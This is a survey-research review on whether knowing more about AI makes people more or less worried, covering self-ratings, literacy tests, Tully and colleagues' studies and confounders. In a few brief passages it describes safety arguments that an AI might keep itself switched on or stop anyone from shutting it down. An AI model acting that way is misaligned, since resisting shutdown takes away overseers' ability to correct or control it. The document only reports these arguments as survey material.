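# Does knowing more about AI make people more or less worried about it?

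## What it means to know about AI and to be concerned about it

Many surveys record both how worried people are about artificial intelligence (AI) and how much they know about it, but so far their results disagree on whether people who know more worry more or less. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions to American adults and AI experts, and found that 51% of the adults and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. This suggests that knowledge reduces worry. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that those who knew least about the arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous were also the least worried about a catastrophe.

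Both findings can be true. The experts in the larger survey knew how to build or study AI systems, while Field's more worried respondents knew certain arguments about where such systems might lead. The kinds of worry also differ, since how people feel about AI in daily life is not the same as whether they think it could cause a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from surveys measuring different kinds of knowledge and worry.

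### Five measures of knowledge

The simplest way to find out what people know is to ask them. Travis M., in *Study Report*, an online study for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans to rate their own knowledge of AI on a scale from "no knowledge" to "world class expert". Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation in Washington, asks a similar question, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" That measures exposure rather than knowledge, since someone can hear a great deal about AI without understanding it. Self-ratings of knowledge also reflect confidence. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, compared a self-rating with a short test in a worldwide survey about science, and concluded that the self-rating depended more on background characteristics such as sex, income and schooling.

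AI literacy, in the strict sense, is the number of questions a person answers correctly on a test, so measuring it doesn't rely on people's confidence in their own knowledge. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, criticised earlier research for mostly recording whether people believed they knew a lot. They wrote a 25-question test and also used a 17-question one written by the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. The best-known model for a knowledge test is a science quiz that Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, trace back to 1988. People mark statements as true or false, such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves" (false). A similar false statement about AI might be that a chatbot looks up its replies in a store of answers that people wrote in advance. Some researchers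 define literacy more broadly. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, quote a definition that includes the skill to judge AI tools critically and to work with them.

Using AI is a looser stand-in for knowing about it. A typical question, from the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is "How often do you use AI at your workplace?" Pollsters group users differently. Navigator Research, an American polling group, counts daily or weekly users as frequent, whereas one of NORC's summary figures combines daily, weekly and occasional users. People can also use a tool well without knowing much about it. The 960 Americans Li and colleagues surveyed were widely aware that chatbots make things up, but often unaware of faults that begin earlier, for example in how developers collect and use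 data.

Technical training means a computer science degree, programming experience or work building AI. Studies usually ask about it to decide who can take part. McClain and colleagues listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and asked each to confirm that their work or research related to AI, machine learning or a similar topic. This screen was fairly loose because the conferences also covered business, policy and ethics, so an "AI expert" in that survey may never have trained a model. Field looked for people with graduate coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience in it.

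The last kind of knowledge is familiarity with safety arguments, the specific reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Field asked "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?" and offered answers from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Most of these trained specialists had at best heard the name, so people can have technical training without being familiar with safety arguments. A weakness of this measure is that it is still a self-rating. It also doesn't distinguish people who studied an argument and rejected it from those who studied it and came away frightened.

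### Three measures of concern

Most polls measure general worry. Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The middle answer matters because many people choose one when a pollster offers it, as *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) points out. Other questions name a harm, such as Quinnipiac University's "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

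Reported concern also depends on who might be harmed. In Travis M.'s sample, 55% reported high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Participants also rated 16 separate concerns, from job losses to weaponised drones, and those who worried about one tended to worry about the rest. A single underlying dimension accounted for about half the variation in their answers, which gives some support for treating concern about AI risk as one thing. But the other half is unexplained, so a survey only about jobs could easily produce a different result from one only about rogue systems.

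Specialists often ask for a probability instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines *P(doom)* as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. There is no standard method for estimating it, and Field cites figures from effectively zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figure also doesn't measure worry. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could give opposite answers to Pew's question if one finds that risk intolerable and the other is untroubled by it.

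Regulatory support means wanting more rules on AI or slower development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, asked whether people support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Support for regulation need not rise or fall with worry. The experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed were far less worried than the public, yet a majority of each group was more concerned that government would regulate AI too little than too much.

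Willingness to use AI, or to have it do a task in place of a person, is another separate matter. Marketing researchers call it AI receptivity. It is a poor guide to fear, because Tully and colleagues found that people with higher test scores feared AI less but were also less keen to use it.

### Four predictions

The oldest prediction is that knowledge reduces worry. Scholars of public attitudes to science call this the deficit model. According to the model, as Allum and colleagues summarise it, public resistance to a technology comes from "ignorance, superstition and fear", so people who come to understand the science should also come to share the experts' more favourable view. If the model holds for AI, worry should fall steadily as knowledge rises.

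Knowing more about AI could equally make people more worried, because someone who has never learned how AI systems fail, or never encountered the safety arguments, knows of fewer reasons to worry. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study of ChatGPT by Lee and others, in which people who knew more about the chatbot saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Surveys count both knowing about AI and having used it as knowledge, but in this study the two were associated with different attitudes. Field suggests that knowledge could also make researchers more worried, since their scepticism about catastrophe may come more from not having read the literature than from disagreeing with it.

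Knowledge might also make no difference, because worry comes from other sources, such as distrust of companies and governments. Travis M. had expected that greater knowledge might raise or lower concern, but found no sign of a link in either direction. However, only one participant claimed no knowledge and only ten claimed to be experts, so the result is mostly about people in between.

The last prediction is that knowledge strengthens existing loyalties. People who know more can better defend what their side already believes, so the camps move further apart as their members learn. This is easy to mistake for no effect in survey data. If worry rises with knowledge in one camp and falls by as much in the other, average worry across the whole sample stays flat as knowledge increases, and an analyst will see the pattern only by splitting the sample into camps.

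### Correlation, regression and confounders

An invented example shows how the statistics in these studies work. Suppose 100 people with high incomes and 100 with low incomes take a ten-question quiz about AI and rate their worry from 0 to 10. Among the high earners, 80 get 8 answers right and 20 get 3 right. Among the low earners, 20 get 8 right and 80 get 3 right. Every high earner rates their worry at 4 and every low earner at 6, perhaps because the low earners fear for their jobs.

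Across all 200 people, those with 8 right answers have an average worry of 4.4, and those with 3 have an average of 5.6. A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 (a perfect line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line link) to +1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). Here it is −0.6. Squaring it gives 36%, the share of the variation in worry that goes along with quiz scores. A *regression coefficient* measures how steep the link is. Five more right answers go with 1.2 points less worry, so the coefficient is −0.24 points per answer.

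And yet in this example knowing more about AI does nothing to anyone's worry. Compare high earners only with other high earners and the worry is 4 whatever the quiz score; among low earners it is always 6. Income is a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both knowledge and concern and so creates a link between them. Researchers deal with confounders by putting them into the regression. The equation that Allum and colleagues used is typical:

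attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The coefficient of interest, b₁, is the difference in attitude associated with one more unit of knowledge among people of the same gender, age and education. In the invented data, adding income to the equation would change the coefficient on knowledge from −0.24 to 0. To compare surveys with different quizzes, researchers often standardise b₁ by expressing both knowledge and attitude in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.

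The correlation between self-rated knowledge and worry in Travis M.'s data was −0.06, which may be due to chance. If there were no link between the two, a sample of that size would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in four.

None of this shows whether knowledge affects concern or concern affects knowledge. A regression can adjust only for confounders that researchers measured. People who like AI may also choose to read more about it, while those who dread it may avoid jobs building it. This effect, called *selection*, can produce a strong link between knowledge and concern even if learning about AI doesn't change how worried people are.

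### The record on other technologies

The deficit model has a long but mixed record in other fields. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They reanalysed the raw data instead of collecting published results, partly because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Across all kinds of knowledge and attitude, the link was reliably positive but very small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.08. A person one standard deviation above average in scientific knowledge was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science or technology than an otherwise similar person with average knowledge.

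The link between knowledge and attitudes also changed with the subject. The coefficient between general scientific knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole was 0.14. For attitudes to genetically modified food it was about zero, and for attitudes to environmental science it was slightly negative. But knowledge of biology and genetics was positively linked with attitudes to genetically modified food, so a quiz on the relevant science predicted opinion about a disputed technology better than a general quiz did. That is a reason to expect general tests of AI knowledge to predict specific worries poorly, though the analogy is limited because the attitude scales here measured many kinds of approval and disapproval, not just fear.

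Sturgis and colleagues later repeated the exercise with about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People with more scientific knowledge had more positive attitudes to science in every country except Morocco, and the standardised coefficient was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14. The knowledge test had only three items, one of which asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. The attitude questions were broad, asking for example whether science would improve life for the next generation. The study is good evidence that people who know more about science tend to view it more favourably, but it provides little evidence about attitudes to any particular technology.

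The result was different for climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested them on basic science and arithmetic puzzles. A deficit theorist would expect knowledge to raise concern, since scientists are worried about climate change. But the correlation between science literacy and concern was −0.05, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction.

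Then they split the sample by values. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, gave climate change an average risk of 7.4. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect established rank and dislike interference with business, gave it 3.15. In the egalitarian group, concern rose slightly with scores on the combined science and arithmetic test (a correlation of 0.08), and in the other group it fell slightly (−0.12). The best-informed members of the two groups were therefore the furthest apart, and the same was true for nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues tentatively suggest that people use their knowledge to find and defend their own group's view, because one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate but may lose them their friends. The survey could not test this explanation directly. The correlations inside each group are also small, and the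 distance between the groups was large to begin with.

### The level of concern in late 2026

Americans were highly concerned about AI by the autumn of 2026, however pollsters measured it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. The concerned share had been 37% in 2021, and the figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) show that nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In an October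 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow.

When 86% of a country gives the same answer about safety standards, well-informed and badly informed people cannot differ by much, so a small gap on regulation may only mean that nearly everyone agrees. The hardening prediction requires camps that already disagree, so the party figures are relevant to it. In October 2025 Travis M. found that political leaning did not predict overall concern about AI. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Pew figures that Roser gives. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was being developed too fast. The questions and samples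 differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend. But if the parties are starting to take sides on AI, studies from 2024 or 2025 may understate how far knowledge now divides people.

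## Self-rated knowledge and concern

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge mostly have little or no link with how much risk they see in AI. In the study by Travis M., which combined a survey with an experiment, 403 participants rated each of the 16 concerns in October 2025 from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned"). Each person's overall concern was the average of their ratings. The median was 2.63, and three-quarters of participants averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

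Self-rated knowledge had a Spearman correlation of −0.06 with this average (p = 0.24). This statistic compares people's rank on one scale with their rank on the other, so it can pick up any steady rise or fall, even a curved one. With 403 people, the margin of error is about 0.1 either way, which puts the true correlation between about −0.16 and 0.04. A strong link between how much people think they know and how worried they are is therefore unlikely, at least among people like these participants.

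Spearman's ρ would miss a curve, though. Worry could be highest among people who know a little about AI and lower among both novices and experts. Travis M. looked for this by adding the square of knowledge to a regression:

concern = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × knowledge² + error

b₂ would be negative if concern were highest among people with moderate self-rated knowledge, and positive if it were lowest among them. The estimate was 0.03 (p = 0.44), and the whole equation accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in concern.

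Other traits did not predict concern much better. Travis M. ran a regression with twelve of them, including age, education, income, religiosity and three measures of political leaning, as well as self-rated knowledge. Together they accounted for 8% of the variation in concern. Only women (coefficient 0.25) and spiritual people (0.12) were noticeably more concerned. The other 92% comes from noise in people's answers and from things the regression left out, which might include trust in AI companies or bad experiences with AI.

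### Ten experts and one novice

Of the ten self-described experts, four called themselves world-class. If concern typically varies by about one point from person to person, the average for a group of ten has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Experts could be half a point more or less worried than everyone else, and a sample this small would probably not reveal it. Only one person reported "no knowledge", so there is no average for novices. Having so few people at either end of the scale most weakens the test for a curve, because a curve shows most clearly there.

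It is also doubtful that the ten people were experts. Four people out of 403 is 1%, and it would be surprising if 1% of people on an online recruitment platform were among the world's leading authorities on AI. The ten people's answers can't substitute for those of the conference speakers McClain and colleagues surveyed.

### Longer descriptions of the dangers

The experiment varied how much participants read about each concern instead of relying on self-ratings. Travis M. randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. The longer text on scams described criminals who clone a child's voice and phone the parents for money. The longer text on superintelligence included a simple version of one of the safety arguments, that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible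 would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it.

Participants who read the full descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because participants were assigned their reading at random, confounders such as gender or income are unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but a small one is possible. If concern again varies by about one point from person to person, the margin of error is about 0.2, so the true effect could range from a very slight fall in concern to a rise of about a third of a point. The 0.14 is also an average over 16 descriptions, and one of them may have alarmed people much more than the rest.

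Travis M. argues that the experiment supports the survey result, since giving people information didn't change their views on average. This support is limited, because reading a paragraph about voice cloning teaches someone only a fact or two about AI. The descriptions also focused on dangers, whereas people who study AI learn how it works and what it can't do as well. One explanation Travis M. offers is that participants already had stable views, and 74% of them claimed at least moderate knowledge. Another is that they were already too worried for more information to matter. That seems less likely, because the typical participant's concern was well below the maximum of 4.

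### Other surveys with self-ratings

*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed survey answers from 3,915 people in a panel designed to represent the Dutch population. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI, which the paper calls AI literacy, by scoring five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was about noticing when a website or app uses AI to personalise what it shows. The average score was 2.60, so the sample included many people who claimed to know very little. Those who claimed to know more were slightly more likely to expect that automated decisions would make healthcare fairer and be helpful (standardised coefficients of 0.048 and 0.047). They were not significantly more or less likely to call such decisions risky (−0.017).

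The same people also rated how familiar they were with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots. Those who rated themselves more familiar thought automated decisions in healthcare would be more helpful (0.184) but also riskier (0.068). One possible reason for the link with risk is that the list includes deepfakes, which are best known for the harm they do. The two self-ratings in this questionnaire were related differently to perceived risk, so a null result from one question is weak evidence that self-rated knowledge and perceived risk are unrelated.

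In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Germans to rate their own knowledge of AI on a five-point scale from "I know nothing about AI" to "I know a lot about AI". Participants then read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each take legal advice from AI, and another AI tool settles the dispute without a human judge. They said whether the benefits of each use outweighed the risks. Self-rated knowledge did not significantly predict their verdict on AI legal advice (0.096) or on AI mediation (0.007), but whether they thought AI systems were fair and trustworthy did (0.232 and 0.263). Because participants judged only the balance of benefits and risks, the results can't show whether people who rated their knowledge higher saw more of both.

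This is only weak evidence that knowledge has no effect on concern. Someone who sees large benefits and large risks may give the same answer as someone who sees little of either. The regression also controlled for how fair people thought AI was. If learning about AI makes people trust it more, and trust makes them accept the risks, that adjustment removes part of the effect of knowledge.

In Germany, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, which asked "How well informed do you feel about AI?" They analysed it with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the other answers that help to predict it. From the network they calculated how much of the variation in an outcome Y goes along with a single input X:

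S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The share for self-rated knowledge is how much the average outcome varies between groups (people who feel very poorly informed, rather poorly informed and so on) relative to how much the outcome varies between individuals. The shares for different inputs overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.

How well informed people felt accounted for 11.7% of the variation in whether they had heard of the European Union's planned AI law. An estimated 14% of those who felt very poorly informed had heard of it, compared with 32% of those who felt very well informed. But how informed people felt accounted for only 0.9% of the variation in fear that AI will become uncontrollable, and 0.5% of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI, which about 90% of respondents supported. Media exposure was more closely related to support, which was 92% among people who had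 recently seen or heard something about AI in the media and 82% among those who had not.

The main exceptions come from a group of psychologists in Tübingen. *An artificial intelligence perspective* (Said, Potinteu and colleagues, 2023) examines how knowledge and confidence relate to the risks and benefits people see in AI. According to Kieslich and colleagues' summary, it found that people with higher knowledge tend to underestimate the risks. But nobody knows the correct level of risk for most uses of AI, so a lower rating is not necessarily an underestimate.

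Two members of the group later co-wrote *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions* (Said, Schumacher and Huff), a study of medical AI with 750 people. Knowledge of AI and self-rated knowledge were both linked to lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. Self-ratings may have shown a link here and not elsewhere because the sample included 129 current or former AI students and 11 AI experts. That made the range of knowledge unusually wide, and a link is easier to detect when people differ a lot. The result could also arise because people who choose to study AI probably liked it beforehand. The 11 experts saw fewer benefits than the students and laypeople did, but 11 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

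### What self-ratings measure

How much people say they know about AI has little to do with how they score on a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test, and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. The tests themselves seem sound, because in one of the studies, scores on a 51-question test correlated at 0.58 with scores on a different knowledge test, but at only 0.04 with self-ratings.

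Perhaps people were rating themselves on one kind of knowledge and answering questions about another. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, avoided this by writing self-ratings and test questions for the same four areas: understanding AI, using it, evaluating it and the ethics of it. For example, a teacher might rate their skill at using AI applications, then pick the classroom task best suited to a chatbot setting that makes answers more varied. Among 288 Taiwanese teachers, the correlations between self-ratings and test results were still only 0.07 to 0.24, according to Verí. Some teachers rated themselves too high and others too low.

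This changes how to read the result from Travis M. Suppose that real knowledge reduces worry, with a correlation of −0.3, and that self-ratings are related to worry only because they partly reflect real knowledge. Verí's correlation between self-ratings and real knowledge is 0.055, so the correlation between self-ratings and worry would be 0.055 × −0.3, or about −0.02. Researchers would need nearly 30,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a link that small. A study of 403 people can therefore find no link between self-ratings and worry even if Tully and colleagues are right that people with higher test scores fear AI less.

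Much of what self-ratings measure is confidence. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) covers an experiment in which people judged AI-generated video. Participants who reported higher AI literacy performed better, but they were also more likely to overestimate their score, to rank themselves too high relative to other people and to be too sure of their answers. Older participants were also more overconfident, because they performed worse but didn't rate themselves correspondingly lower. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) describes a similar problem among 246 people who used AI to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident about how well they had done but judged it less accurately. Neither experiment measured fear of AI, but both suggest that a high self-rating can come from confidence as well as knowledge.

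Self-ratings also reflect interest. In the German network, interest in AI helped to predict how well informed people felt. It also accounted for 37.3% of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, compared with 5.6% for feeling informed. An estimated 66% of people with no interest in AI saw it mainly as a risk, compared with 25% of the most interested. If a survey measures only how informed people feel, an effect of interest could therefore be mistaken for an effect of knowledge. The network can't show whether interest makes people more positive about AI or being positive makes them more interested, because Cremaschi and colleagues did not allow arrows from attitudes to interest.

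Gender could also confound the link between self-rated knowledge and worry. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports that men averaged 29.66 and women 28.10 on the 51-question test, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap in self-ratings will be wider if men rate their knowledge higher than equally knowledgeable women do. Women were also more worried in Travis M.'s data, so gender could make people who claim more knowledge look calmer than they otherwise would. Travis M. included gender in the regression, but researchers can't adjust for confidence unless they measure it.

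People with strong opinions, whether positive or negative, may also be more confident in their knowledge. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues found this for attitudes to genetics and related sciences in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023), though the confidence was not always justified. If the same is true of AI, people who call themselves knowledgeable would include both the most enthusiastic and the most frightened. Their average worry could then match everyone else's even if their answers varied much more. A correlation or a test for a curve would miss this, because both measure differences in average worry, not how widely answers vary.

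Knowledge may also change what people worry about without changing how much they worry. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* reports a survey of healthcare staff that found no significant link between self-rated AI knowledge and the legal, technical, cultural or expertise barriers that staff saw to using AI. Interviews suggested this was because some people who claimed high knowledge had only a popular-science understanding, while those with real technical experience had replaced general unease with specific worries about error rates and legal liability.

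## Scores on AI knowledge tests and fear of AI

People who score higher on a test of AI knowledge seem slightly less afraid of AI, but they are usually less willing to use it. Both findings come from Tully and colleagues, whose paper in the *Journal of Marketing* contains seven studies. The first compared countries, and the other six measured AI knowledge and receptivity to AI in individuals. Only Study 5 also measured fear of AI.

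### What the tests ask

The 25-question test began as 47 questions based on research and teaching materials about AI, algorithms and digital literacy. Data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT helped remove questions that were too easy, too obscure or likely to go out of date. One remaining question is about what training data is for, and another is about the name of the technology that makes fake clips of real people (deepfake). Others have little to do with AI, such as one about who is not allowed to receive a patient's records under American health privacy law.

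Each of the test's 17 questions covers a different AI competency from a published list. One question is how supervised machine learning algorithms learn (from labelled data), and another is which of four things is not a likely future application of AI (time travel). The right answer to three of the questions is "All of the above".

A high score therefore shows basic familiarity with AI, not expertise. Neither test covers the safety arguments. The closest question on the shorter test is about which of four options is a key ethical issue. The correct answer is privacy, and the wrong options include CPU usage. Someone could get full marks without having heard why an AI system might resist being switched off. Scores also partly reflect general knowledge. In Study 3, they correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature.

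### Who is willing to use AI

Low scorers were more receptive to AI in every study, except for one kind of task in Study 7. The correlations in this table are calculated from Tully and colleagues' published test statistics.

| Study | Participants | Test (average score) | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 234 American undergraduates | 25 questions (17.0) | Would use AI for four written assignments | −0.23 |
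| 3 | 401 Mechanical Turk workers | 17 questions (12.5) | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans from a panel matched to the population | 25 questions (13.2) | Prefers AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 people on Prolific | 17 questions (12.6) | Agrees with four statements about AI products and companies | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 Mechanical Turk workers | 25 questions (18.5) | Prefers AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |
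| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions (10.0) | Prefers AI to a human for ten tasks | About −0.24 or +0.16, depending on the tasks |

When the researchers asked 301 people on Prolific to guess, 64% expected the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, who all said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

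Tully and colleagues think low scorers are keener on AI because it seems magical to them. If an AI system can predict whether a joke will be funny, people may assume that it has a sense of humour and be awestruck. They have less reason for awe if they know that the system is matching patterns in data. In Study 4, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" on a seven-point scale, and low scorers agreed with them more.

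Study 7 tested this idea by changing the tasks. One group considered ten tasks that seem to need distinctly human traits, such as writing an opinion piece or counselling dying patients. The other considered ten tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet or analysing medical test results. Each extra right answer on the knowledge test went with 0.12 points less preference for AI on a seven-point scale for the first list, and 0.08 points more for the second. So people who know more about AI may want it for different jobs, rather than being more reluctant to use it in general.

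There is weaker evidence that people with lower scores are more willing to use AI because it seems magical. In Study 4, each extra right answer lowered preference for AI by 0.10 points. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through a third variable, the researchers attributed only 0.01 to 0.03 of those points to AI seeming magical. They also tried to change how magical AI seemed by describing AI-written music to 1,032 people as either enchanting or efficient, then asked whether they would use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. If magic explained the link between low scores and willingness, the link should have been stronger after the enchanting description. It was a little stronger, but the difference could easily have been chance.

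### More afraid and more receptive

In Study 5, participants took the 17-question test and said how much they feared four things, from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very much"):

- AI will make us lose our humanity.
- AI will turn against humans.
- AI will make humans obsolete.
- AI will make humans lose the ability to connect with each other.

Tully and colleagues averaged the four answers. Each extra right answer on the test went with 0.09 points less fear, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.28, so the difference in fear for one standard deviation of knowledge is

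−0.09 × 2.28 ≈ −0.2 points on a seven-point scale

The correlation follows from the published t statistic of −3.56, with 998 degrees of freedom:

r = t / √(t² + df) = −3.56 / √(12.7 + 998) ≈ −0.11

This link is small, accounting for about 1.3% of the variation in fear. If fear follows a bell curve, there is about a 56% chance that someone who scored a standard deviation above average is less afraid than someone who scored a standard deviation below. With no link, the chance would be 50%. The direction matches the deficit model's prediction, and the size is close to the correlation of 0.08 that Allum and colleagues found between scientific knowledge and approval of science and technology.

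The same low scorers were also slightly more receptive to AI. The four statements about receptivity were that AI products will profoundly change the participant's daily life, that they make life easier, that they have more benefits than drawbacks, and that the participant trusts companies using AI as much as other companies. Agreement fell by 0.04 points with each extra right answer, which is less than half the size of the link between scores and fear. The first statement is an odd measure of receptivity, because someone who dreads AI may well agree that it will profoundly change their life.

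Low scorers can, as a group, be both more afraid of AI and more receptive to it. The trainee teacher study *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* points out that positive and negative attitudes to AI are not opposite ends of one scale, and that someone can find AI useful while fearing what it will do to society. The results are also averages, so the frightened low scorers may not be the keen ones. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for fear and for how capable participants thought AI was, the link between low scores and receptivity became stronger, which makes sense if fear puts some low scorers off AI products they would otherwise welcome.

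The paper doesn't explain why low scorers were more afraid. One possibility is that people who think AI has beliefs and feelings find it easier to imagine it turning against them. Low scorers rated AI as less capable of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song, so their greater fear didn't come from thinking AI was more powerful. Their fear is therefore probably different from that of people who know the safety arguments, which are mostly about what very capable systems might do. The published result is an average of four fears, only one of which is close to a catastrophe, so it is unclear whether low scorers were more afraid of AI turning against humans or mainly of people losing touch with each other.

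The fear result is also not adjusted for confounders, and gender probably accounts for some of it. Men scored higher than women on the same test in Study 3, with a correlation of 0.21 between being male and the score, and women are more worried about AI in other surveys. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025, 51% of women and 45% of men put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. If women are about a quarter of a standard deviation more afraid than men, as Travis M.'s figures roughly imply, gender alone would create a correlation of about −0.03 between test scores and fear, around a quarter of the link in Study 5.

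Education is less likely to explain the link between AI knowledge and worry, because it would have to be related to both. People with degrees do score higher on AI tests. On the 51-question test in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, they averaged 31.0 and people without degrees averaged 26.9, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. But in the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48% of people with four-year degrees rated AI as highly risky for society, the same share as among people with no education beyond high school.

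### "The less they trust it"

News coverage has made the paper sound as if knowledge makes people more suspicious of AI. In *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*, an article for the website Futurism, Tangermann summed up the paper as "The More People Learn About AI, the Less They Trust It". A reader could easily conclude that teaching people about AI would alarm them.

The paper provides no evidence that learning about AI changes how much people fear it, because the researchers compared people who already knew different amounts and didn't track anyone as they learned. People with higher scores tended mainly to be less willing to use AI, though they also tended to fear it less. Willingness to use AI is a poor guide to fear, since someone who wouldn't want a chatbot to write their wedding speech isn't necessarily afraid of chatbots, and people who use one at work every day may still fear that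 it will make them obsolete.

High scorers also rated AI as more capable in Study 5 and were more willing to adopt new technology in general in Study 3. In a follow-up to Study 6 with 202 people, they thought it was more ethical to have AI do the 26 tasks. Tangermann mentions that low scorers were more concerned about AI's effect on humanity, but attributes this finding to Study 2, in which the researchers did not ask the 234 students about fear.

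The headline has some basis, because one of the four statements about receptivity in Study 5 was about trust in companies that use AI. In a short article for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) also write that AI inspires trust when it feels magical. But the article's own headline is about adoption, which most of their studies measured.

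### Could inattentive respondents explain both results?

Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will score low on a knowledge test, whatever they know. Guessing gives an average of 4.25 right answers out of 17. If such people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, they will agree both that AI makes life easier and that it will turn against humans. Low scorers would then look more receptive to AI and more afraid of it, even if knowledge were unrelated to either.

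A few inattentive participants could account for the whole link in Study 5, where each right answer went with 0.09 points less fear. Suppose that knowledge makes no difference to fear among attentive participants, and that inattentive ones guess on the test and report 1.5 points more fear. About 40 inattentive participants among the 1,000 would then be enough to produce the link.

Many participants in these studies were not reading carefully. Study 2 included a question that appeared to ask about marital status but told students to choose "married" whether or not it was true, and 41.9% of them failed it. Tully and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who failed, but kept them because failing was related to test scores. The correlation was weak (0.13), and the paper does not make clear whether those who failed scored higher or lower. The link between low scores and willingness to use AI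 was significant with or without them. Neither keeping nor excluding them is ideal. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varies with age, gender and education, so excluding inattentive people is likely to bias the sample.

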